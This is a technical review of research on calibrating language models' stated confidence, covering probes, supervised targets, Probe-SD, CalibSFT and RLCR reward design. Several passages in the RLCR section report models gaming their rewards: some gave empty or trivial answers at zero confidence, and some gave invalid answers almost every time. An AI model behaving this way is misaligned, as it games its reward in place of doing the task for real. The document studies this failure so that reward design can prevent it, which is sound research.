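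Kadavath and colleagues also trained their pretrained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Its predictions also changed with the information in the prompt. For example, it predicted an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and this rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. After training on trivia alone, its predictions separated right from wrong answers well on arithmetic (AUROC 0.928) but poorly on completing a passage of text (0.606).

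To check whether these predictions reflected more than a question's general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size, A and B, with different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average prediction was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's predictions therefore partly reflected its own ability to answer, but the difference was only five to seven percentage points.

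A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked which confidence signal users of RLHF models should trust. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science and common misconceptions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what they called the model's conditional probabilities. However, most providers did not reveal token probabilities, so the team estimated them by drawing ten answers and counting how many agreed. In effect, the study compared stated confidence with the consistency of a model's answers.

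GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled estimate on both trivia (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.078) and common misconceptions (0.350 against 0.445). Asking it for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE on misconceptions to 0.198. But Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled estimate on science questions (0.265 against 0.216).

Better calibration did not always make confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Tian and colleagues measured the accuracy of each model's most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. On trivia, this score was lower with stated confidence than with sampling for GPT-4 (0.937 against 0.950), Claude 1 (0.839 against 0.915) and Llama-2-70B-Chat (0.793 against 0.865), but slightly higher for ChatGPT and Claude 2. On common misconceptions, it was higher with stated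 confidence for every model except Claude 1, and GPT-4's score rose from 0.462 to 0.622. Part of these differences may come from the answers themselves, because the sampling method used the most common of ten answers.

Tian and colleagues also compared Llama-2-70B before and after chat training, using its actual token probabilities. Both ECE and the score for keeping only the most confident answers generally got worse. Chat training may therefore have removed some of the signal as well as distorting it, though that score also falls if a model becomes less accurate.

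### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Both early studies treat a model's stated confidence as an estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it is better understood as a measure of how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

The experiment has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question. In a separate request, it is given the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Some models also give a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model is given the question and its answer again and chooses between showing the answer to a user and abstaining. The prompt for this choice doesn't include the earlier rating, and nothing in the first phase mentions that a choice will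 follow.

Kumaran tested this on four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered four-option factual questions from SimpleQA and harder, ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. For comparison, Kumaran rescaled the probability of the chosen option with a temperature fitted on separate questions.

The rescaled probabilities show that these aligned models still carry a usable signal of their uncertainty. The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the original probabilities were extremely overconfident. After rescaling, their ECE was 0.019 to 0.071, compared with 0.087 to 0.408 for the ten-step ratings. They also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. Both measures improved for every model on both tests, so the token probabilities contained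 information that the ratings left out.

Kumaran then asked how well each signal predicted the later decision to abstain. The results for SimpleQA, all AUROCs, are:

| Model | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, abstention | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
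| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Stated confidence predicted what the model would do much better than it predicted whether the model was right. Across both tests, the median gap between the AUROCs for behavior and correctness was 0.13 for the ten-step confidence ratings and 0.018 for token probabilities. This difference was less clear in some models. Gemma 3's token probabilities had a gap of 0.14, and GPT-4o's token probabilities predicted abstention better than its ten-step ratings did.

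The wording of the second-phase prompt did not explain the gap. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of SimpleQA questions with the standard prompt, which urged caution, and on 35% without the warning. Even then, the median gap for the ratings across the four models was still 0.16.

### Is abstention only a threshold on confidence?

A simpler possible explanation for the gap is that stated confidence is an ordinary estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below some threshold. Confidence would then predict abstention very well because it determines the decision, but it would predict correctness less well because even a good estimate leaves some uncertainty about which answers are right.

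This effect can be large even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose the model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it abstains below 0.5. Every answer it gives then has higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 5/6, or about 0.83, because some answers with 30% confidence are right and some with 80% confidence are wrong. The gap of 0.17 is larger than the median that Kumaran measured.

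Kumaran recognises that the gap alone proves little and answers with a residual analysis. It treats the rescaled token probability as the best available measure of the model's evidence for its answer. For each model and test, a regression predicts stated confidence from token probability:

$$\text{stated confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{token probability} + \varepsilon .$$

The residual *ε* is the part of stated confidence that token probability does not explain. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is measurement noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, the residual should still predict abstention.

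The residual of the ten-step confidence ratings, the part that token probability doesn't explain, predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, its median was 0.49, about chance. The part of token probability that stated confidence doesn't explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). The strength of the ratings' residual varied widely. On SimpleQA, it kept 90% of the ratings' power to predict abstention in Gemma 4 but only 17% in GPT-4o.

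A weakness of this argument is that the residual should predict abstention under the threshold explanation too, even if the model has no separate readiness to commit. In that explanation, the model abstains when its confidence, including any noise, falls below the threshold, so noise that lowers confidence also makes abstention more likely. The analysis does rule out the residual being extra evidence about correctness, but it cannot distinguish a separate signal of commitment from random error that affects both the rating and the decision. Either way, part of the confidence these models state is unrelated to whether they are right, and calibration training would have to reduce that part.

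Kumaran also looked at activations, guided by earlier work on where a model stores its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) disrupted Gemma 3 27B's access to its own answer, then restored the original activations at one position in the text at a time. Restoring them just after the answer brought back part of the stated confidence, but restoring them one position later did not. The model therefore seems to form some of its confidence as soon as it has answered and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

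Kumaran trained two probes at the same position in Gemma 4, before any mention of abstaining in its input. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other whether the model would later abstain. The abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe only about 0.66. Gemma 3 gave almost the same result. The two probes' directions in activation space were nearly perpendicular. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the signals are separate, but most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

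The correctness probe is less encouraging, because its 0.66 is about what Gemma 4's rescaled token probabilities achieved on the same questions. At this position, a linear probe found no information about correctness beyond what those probabilities already showed.

The steering test asked whether the internal state behind stated confidence influences the decision. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations over 100 answers with high stated confidence and subtracted the average over 100 with low stated confidence, which gives a direction **w**. The same procedure with token probability gives another direction, **v**. To isolate what is specific to stated confidence, Kumaran removed the part of **w** that lies along **v**:

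$$\mathbf{w}_{\perp} = \mathbf{w} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^{2}}\,\mathbf{v} .$$

Kumaran then added or subtracted this direction in the model's activations at the point where the model chooses whether to abstain, and counted the abstentions on 200 other questions. Pushing towards low confidence raised the abstention rate more than pushing towards high confidence lowered it, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. The part of **v** specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

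Something specific to stated confidence can therefore change the decision, not just correlate with it. But a model that applied a threshold to a noisy internal estimate would respond to steering in the same way, so this test does not settle the dispute either. Kumaran ran the test only on Gemma 4 because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

### Models that reason first

The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think. Kumaran tested them on four benchmarks, the hardest being Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median of 0.16.

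In reasoning models, it is harder to tell which signal carries information about uncertainty. Yaldiz and colleagues found that a reasoning model's final token mostly copies a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. For most of the multiple-choice tests, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and read the option probabilities there. Even so, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B had an AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probability. Without reasoning, the same model had an AUROC of 0.645 for stated confidence and 0.714 for token probability.

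### What probes find in forecasting models

Because token probabilities are so uninformative in reasoning models, a probe is a natural alternative. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The probe was far better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. The model therefore seems to have kept the signal but reported its confidence on the wrong scale. The probe learned its scale from thousands of forecasts labelled right or wrong. The model's stated probabilities above 50% remained too high, even though the prompts explained that a Brier scoring rule would reward accurate ones.

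In two general-purpose models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, the probes also improved discrimination:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Some of this advantage could come from reasoning that already contained a draft answer or a probability. After the researchers removed such cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still led by 0.110 in AUROC (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). GLM-4.7-Flash's lead shrank to 0.055, and its interval included zero. There is therefore good evidence that GLM-4.5-Air's activations hold information missing from its stated probability, but the evidence for GLM-4.7-Flash is weak.

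The study concludes that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", but its results suggest some caution about the word "self-knowledge". The questions came with news articles, and Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the answer, but only about 30% of the time when they did not. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting whether the answer was in the prompt. Consistent with this, probes that read the activations before any reasoning began already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a signal helps identify which forecasts to trust, but it may reflect the evidence in the prompt more than the model's knowledge of itself. Separate experiments are needed to find out what confidence tracks once a model has learned to report it.

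The study also tested whether a probe still adds anything after calibration training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with DCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that optimises reasoning and stated confidence separately. They fitted probes to the model with and without this training and tested them on 145 harder competition problems, with four attempts at each.

Without DCPO, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, and the best signal from the model's output, its token probabilities over the whole response, reached 0.752. With DCPO, the figures rose to 0.929 and 0.865. Calibration training made the output much more informative, but the activations still held information about errors that the output lacked. Without DCPO, the probe was also far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. With DCPO, it was worse calibrated, at 0.143 against 0.125 for stated confidence that the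 researchers had rescaled after training.

The size of these changes is uncertain because the problems used to fit the probe overlapped with the kind of problems DCPO had trained on. But if some information remains unreported, a developer could train the model to state the probe's estimate, which is the idea behind a supervised method called Probe-SD.

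## How can supervised fine-tuning teach a model to state its confidence?

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target output for every training example. The right confidence depends on the model as well as the question, so researchers have to compute a target number rather than take it from an answer key. They can base it on the model's accuracy, the agreement among its answers, a probe or a scoring rule, and that choice determines what the model learns to report.

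Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, were the first to train a model this way. They used the pretrained 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and tested it on arithmetic. GPT-3's arithmetic differs greatly from people's, so the model could not succeed by copying how people express doubt. The researchers split addition and subtraction into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each, about 10,000 in all. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. If GPT-3 got 32 out of 100 three-digit subtractions right, it learned to put "32%" after every answer of that type, whether right or wrong.

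These targets are calibrated by construction, since 32% of the answers labelled "32%" are right. But they ignore differences between questions of the same type. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which could get a low target just because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

After training, GPT-3's stated confidence was well calibrated on addition and subtraction and moderately calibrated on other arithmetic. It seemed to state only confidence values that had appeared in its training data. Fifty examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, worked almost as well as training on 10,000, so GPT-3 may have mainly needed to learn how to report an estimate it could already make. Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but supervised training was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

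### Accuracy over repeated answers

Researchers can set a separate confidence target for each question by having the model answer it several times and counting how often it is right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, using 2,000 trivia questions and ten answers to each. Cacioli converted the number of right answers into a target between 5% (none right) and 95% (all right), then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by that target.

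Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a filter that kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. Training with the filter failed, lowering the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on new trivia questions from 0.554 to 0.509. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including every question that the model got wrong all ten times. The remaining confidence targets were almost all high, so the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question.

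Training on all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. To check that the targets were responsible, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same answers with the targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, about chance. The two copies fitted their training data equally well, but only the real targets contained a pattern that carried over to new questions.

The model learned something closer to a right-or-wrong judgment than a graded confidence. Of 1,000 test answers, it gave 498 a confidence of 95% and 494 a confidence of 5%. The first group was right 77% of the time and the second 22%, so the stated numbers were still about 17 or 18 points too extreme. This happened because the training data had few targets in between, as the model had got all ten answers right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%.

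Accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. False answers in the training data may not be the cause, because accuracy had also fallen to 49.6% with the filter. The successful run was improvised after the planned one failed, and it covers only one small model, so it needs repeating.

### Agreement among answers

The target for a model's stated confidence can be its accuracy over repeated answers, which requires an answer key, or its output consistency, which doesn't. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 50 times and gives the right answer 35 times, one particular wrong answer 10 times, and various other wrong answers 5 times. With accuracy as the target, every response gets 0.70. With output consistency, each response gets the share of attempts that reached the same answer, which is 0.70 for the right answer and 0.20 for the most common wrong one.

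Consistency looks better here because it separates the right answer from the wrong one, but a wrong answer would have received 0.70 if the model had reached it 35 times. Training on this target therefore teaches a model to be confident in mistakes it makes consistently. Steyvers and colleagues reduce this problem by converting agreement into a success rate, but the conversion requires an answer key, which measuring agreement alone does not.

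Li, He and colleagues point out in *From Sampling to Cognition* that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that gives one wrong answer ten times from a model that gives ten different wrong answers, since it is zero for both. Their target combines accuracy with agreement among the errors. Reinforcement learning with this target gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 0.075, compared with 0.102 with accuracy alone as the target. However, the target for a wrong answer repeated ten times is 0.25, not 0, so it partly measures the model's conviction rather than its chance of being right.

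### A probe's reading

A probe scores each response without the question having to be repeated. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a probe as the teacher in their method, Probe-SD, so that users of the finished model don't need one.

The method starts by having Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, attempt each training question from the trivia test TriviaQA 20 times, each time writing out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. A linear probe then scores each response from the model's activations at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning. Xi and colleagues fitted this probe beforehand on about 10,000 responses that another model had graded as right or wrong.

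Next, they replaced every confidence the model stated, including any in its reasoning, with the probe's score. For example, one question was about the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed both the "around 85%" in the reasoning and the final 85 to 66, and left the answer as York. Giving a wrong answer a target of 66 isn't in itself a mistake, because about a third of the answers with that score should be wrong.

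Overwriting the confidence numbers can make a response contradict itself, for example when an answer is described as "definitely true" in the reasoning but given a confidence of 35 at the end. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, therefore rated how well the wording of each response fitted its new number. The training data included only responses with the top rating, and at most one per question. This filter did not check whether the answers were right.

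Finally, Xi and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses. They gave extra weight to the tokens of the final confidence, which the much longer reasoning would otherwise have swamped. They also ran the same procedure with other targets, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons available. The results on new TriviaQA questions were:

| Target for stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
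|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.178 | 0.825 |
| The model's original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.814 |
| Accuracy over repeated answers | 0.093 | 0.878 |
| Output consistency | 0.063 | 0.876 |
| Probe score of the response | 0.024 | 0.928 |
| Mean probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 |

Training on the original confidence numbers changed little, so the improvement came from the new numbers, not the extra training. Averaging the probe's scores over all 20 responses to a question worked slightly better still, because the probe is weak at ranking answers to the same question.

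Probe-SD is not strictly post-alignment fine-tuning, because the training started from a base model. The new model could learn Qwen's aligned behavior only from 10,000 trivia responses. Xi and colleagues also tried starting from the aligned model, and its ECE was almost as low, at 0.031. Starting from the base model mainly improved accuracy, which was 74.9% instead of 72.9%. The starting point mattered more for Ministral-3-8B, a reasoning model from Mistral. Its ECE fell from 0.247 to 0.029 when training started from the base model, and to 0.064 when it started from the aligned model.

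Accuracy over repeated answers made a worse target than the probe's scores, which is surprising because it was the better estimate of the model's true accuracy. In a version of the experiment on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the accuracy targets had a root mean squared error of 0.066 on the training questions, compared with 0.255 for the probe's targets. Yet on new questions, the model trained on accuracy had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on the probe's scores.

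Part of the reason is that the probe's scores are less extreme. On TriviaQA, when Xi and colleagues kept the accuracy ranking of the training responses but substituted the probe's range of values, ECE fell from 0.096 to 0.047. They suggest that the rest of the reason is that the probe's score depends only on the model's activations, so the trained model can find the same pattern in a new question. Accuracy also varies for reasons that the activations do not encode, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. The trained models fit targets with the probe's ranking more closely, which supports this explanation.

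### Scoring the answer's probabilities

Fine-tuning can also calibrate a model without target confidence values. Cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, is a proper scoring rule, so the correct answers are sufficient targets. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to recalibrate models after alignment. It measures confidence as the probability of the answer's letter in a multiple-choice test, so the models do not learn to state a number.

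Xiao and colleagues trace overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would give the first response 70% of the probability it gives to the pair. After RLHF or DPO, the model typically gives it more, including on pairs of responses it has never seen. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter even when there is little reason to. The overconfidence they measured is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

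Whether calibration can return without a loss of accuracy depends, in their theory, on a threshold. They define an ideal model as the most accurate one that still has an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the ideal are in the calibratable regime, where ECE can fall to zero at no cost in accuracy. For a reasonably well-trained model, the theory also gives an upper bound:

$$0 \le \text{ECE} \le 2\,(\text{acc}^{*} - \text{acc}),$$

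where acc\* is the ideal model's accuracy. If the ideal is 60% accurate, a model with 50% accuracy should have an ECE of at most 0.2. Models more accurate than the ideal are in the non-calibratable regime, where ECE must stay above zero and developers have to trade some calibration for accuracy.

The threshold is less informative than it sounds. By definition, no model above it has an ECE of zero, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find it for a given model. It also can't be a purely mathematical limit on the usual ECE, because a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, whatever that accuracy is. The two regimes are better understood as describing what fine-tuning tends to produce.

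In the calibratable regime, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is ordinary supervised training on the letter of the right answer. A second version, regularised CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raises accuracy so much that the model reportedly enters the non-calibratable regime, so the method adds a penalty to limit the calibration error. In each round of training, it groups questions by the probability the model gives to its top option and computes the accuracy in each group. If the model is right on 78% of the questions where that probability is between 0.9 and 1, the penalty pulls the probability towards 0.78. As in Lin and colleagues' work, the target is the accuracy on a group of questions, but the questions are grouped by the model's confidence instead of by type.

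Xiao and colleagues trained four aligned models on 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice tests and evaluated them on 2,000 others from the same tests:

| Model | ECE, aligned | ECE, CFT | ECE, regularised CFT | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
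| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT also beat temperature scaling on all four models, though only narrowly on Olmo (0.054 against 0.067). Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE to knowledge the models gained from the training questions, but accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points, far too little to explain most of the fall. The loss function is a likelier cause, since cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for giving the right option almost no probability.

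The large accuracy gains from regularised CFT hardly appeared on a separate science test, so they probably reflect something specific to the three training tests. When the team trained with the calibration penalty alone, the model had an ECE near zero but an accuracy of 25%, the same as random guessing among four options.

The same idea can be applied to confidence stated as a number. ConfTuner, which Xi and colleagues included in their comparison, applies a version of the Brier score to the token that expresses the final confidence. On the aligned Qwen3-14B, it reached an ECE of 0.048 on TriviaQA. ConfTuner trains only the final number, so a confidence stated in the reasoning can differ from it. Among responses that stated both, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

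### Mixing the success rate with the result

Accuracy over repeated answers gives a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question the same target. A bare label of right or wrong separates them but contains no middle values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, combine the two in a method called CalibSFT, which they designed as preparation for reinforcement learning. The target for response *i* to question *x* is

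$$c_i = \lambda q_x + (1-\lambda) z_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

where $q_x$ is the share of the model's responses to the question that are right, and $z_i$ is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The model solved the mathematics problem in 35 of 50 attempts, a success rate of 0.70. Each correct response therefore gets a target confidence of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, and each wrong response gets 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. The average target over all 50 responses is (35 × 0.85 + 15 × 0.35) / 50 = 0.70, which equals the success rate. In each response, the target replaces the confidence the model stated, while the reasoning and answer stay the same.

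Qwen3-8B solved many problems in all 50 attempts or in none, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. To balance the training data, Wang and colleagues drew 349 responses for each of 100 target values. If the sample includes a correct response to the example problem, the model learns to reproduce its reasoning, its answer and the "0.85". If it includes an incorrect response, the model learns to produce only the "0.35", so that it can recognise its errors without learning to repeat them.

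Wang and colleagues prove that the mixed target preserves the right optimum under any proper scoring rule. A model that must state one number for every response to a question gets the best expected score by stating the question's true success rate. But CalibSFT trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the tokens of the number instead of such a rule. This rewards the model for reproducing the mix of targets, not their average. If the model cannot tell its right responses from its wrong ones, it does best on the example problem by stating 0.85 in 70% of responses and 0.35 in the rest. Its average confidence then equals the true success rate, although neither stated number does.

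Their own test of different weights suggests that this matters. The proof also holds when λ is 0 and the targets are just labels of 1 and 0, but a model trained that way had a Brier score of 0.325, compared with 0.177 when λ was 0.5 and 0.199 when only the success rate was used (λ = 1). A λ of 0.5 is also the highest at which a wrong answer to an easy question never gets a higher target than a right answer to a hard one. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the wrong answer gets a target of 0.45 and the right one gets 0.55. If λ were 0.75, the targets would be 0.675 and 0.325.

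Averaged over eight mathematics tests, CalibSFT cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80, while accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5%. The effect on ECE varied widely between tests. On the hard competition problems of AIME 2024, ECE fell from 0.425 to 0.077. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.034 to 0.306, although the model still answered 94.6% of them correctly. The model had become badly underconfident on easy questions, probably because the balanced training data made low and medium confidence far more common than they are on such a test.

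Balancing spread out the stated numbers, which Wang and colleagues want for the reinforcement learning that follows. With balancing, 14% of the model's confidence statements were at the extremes, compared with 76% without it. But the unbalanced version separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (an AUROC of 0.817 against 0.799), so a wider range of numbers doesn't necessarily mean they are more informative.

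### Five targets on the same data

Wang and colleagues also compared their target with four others from earlier work. They chose 2,700 problems that Qwen3-8B solved in one to nine of ten attempts, with equal numbers at each success rate, and kept one right and one wrong response to each. The trained models' average results on the eight mathematics tests were:

| Target | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
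| Success rate over ten answers | 0.735 | 0.192 |
| Token probability of the response | 0.747 | 0.242 |
| Output consistency | 0.577 | 0.394 |
| A language model's rating of the response | 0.711 | 0.323 |
| Success rate mixed with the result (CalibSFT) | 0.797 | 0.177 |

The poor result for consistency is only weak evidence against using it as a source of targets, because Wang and colleagues followed the original method and trained that model only on right responses and for half as many steps. The token-probability targets were all above 0.6, so the model trained on them had no examples of low confidence to learn from. Cacioli's filtered data had the same defect.

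The plain success rate came closest to CalibSFT, with a Brier score only 0.015 worse. The comparison also excludes problems that the model always or never solves, which are the most common kind in practice.

In Xi and colleagues' more even comparison, the consistency target gave a lower ECE than the accuracy target, and the probe's reading gave the lowest. They used trivia and a 14-billion-parameter model, while CalibSFT used mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter model. Neither comparison included the other's best target, so it is unknown whether the probe's reading or CalibSFT's mixed target would do better on the same questions.

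## How can rewards and distillation teach calibrated confidence?

Supervised fine-tuning usually relies on confidence targets that researchers compute before training starts. A target of 0.40 is out of date once the model has learned to solve the problem 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current responses, and on-policy distillation can avoid it too if it keeps recomputing its targets. But both methods train the answers together with the confidence. This creates a new risk, because a model can make its confidence more accurate by making its answers worse.

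### A reward for right answers and accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a confidence term to the usual reward for right answers. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

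$$R = z - (q - z)^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². If *p* is 0.6, a model that states 0.6 scores 0.36 points on average, while a model that states 1 scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

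The reward still favors accurate answers, because *p*² rises with *p*. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct can bring an expected reward of 0.36, while one with a 30% chance can bring at most 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer given at zero confidence receives no reward.

The reward for right answers is essential because, without it, the honest 60% answer would lose 0.24 points on average and the deliberately wrong one would lose none. Damani and colleagues tried training without this reward on a model that had already been through RLVR. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated because these answers were never right.

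### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem an equally good choice. It would make the reward *z* + *z* ln *q* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *q*). A model that honestly states *q* = *p* would then expect

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) .$$

At *p* = 0.3 this comes to 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence still earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

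Damani and colleagues prove which scoring rules avoid this problem. Let *S*(*p*, 1) be the penalty for stating *p* when the answer is right, and *S*(*p*, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. Better answers always earn more if the bonus *λ* for a right answer satisfies

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p .$$

For the squared error, the left side is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

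One experiment tested both rewards on a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw zero to five past draws and was asked to predict the next one, but it could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the squared-error reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it gave an invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

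The collapse did not happen on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the squared-error version. An incentive to answer wrongly does harm only if the model learns to exploit it during training, which is easier when the prompt offers an invalid answer.

### RLCR's results on its own training tasks

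In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and, separately, on mathematics. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so that the model could not answer many of them reliably. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question repeatedly, here 32 times, and training makes the responses that earn more than the group's average more likely. For comparison, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

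| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and nearly matched RLVR's accuracy. On mathematics, though, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones much better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so the solutions contained information that the stated confidence left out. The model's analyses of its mathematics were also generic and seldom mentioned particular steps. Damani and colleagues therefore added a brief round of SFT before RLCR, using 500 analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78,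 with an ECE of 0.08 and an accuracy of 72.2%.

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than RLCR's 0.69. The token probabilities still held a usable signal after RLVR, and RLCR may partly have taught the model to report it. On mathematics, the same token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52.

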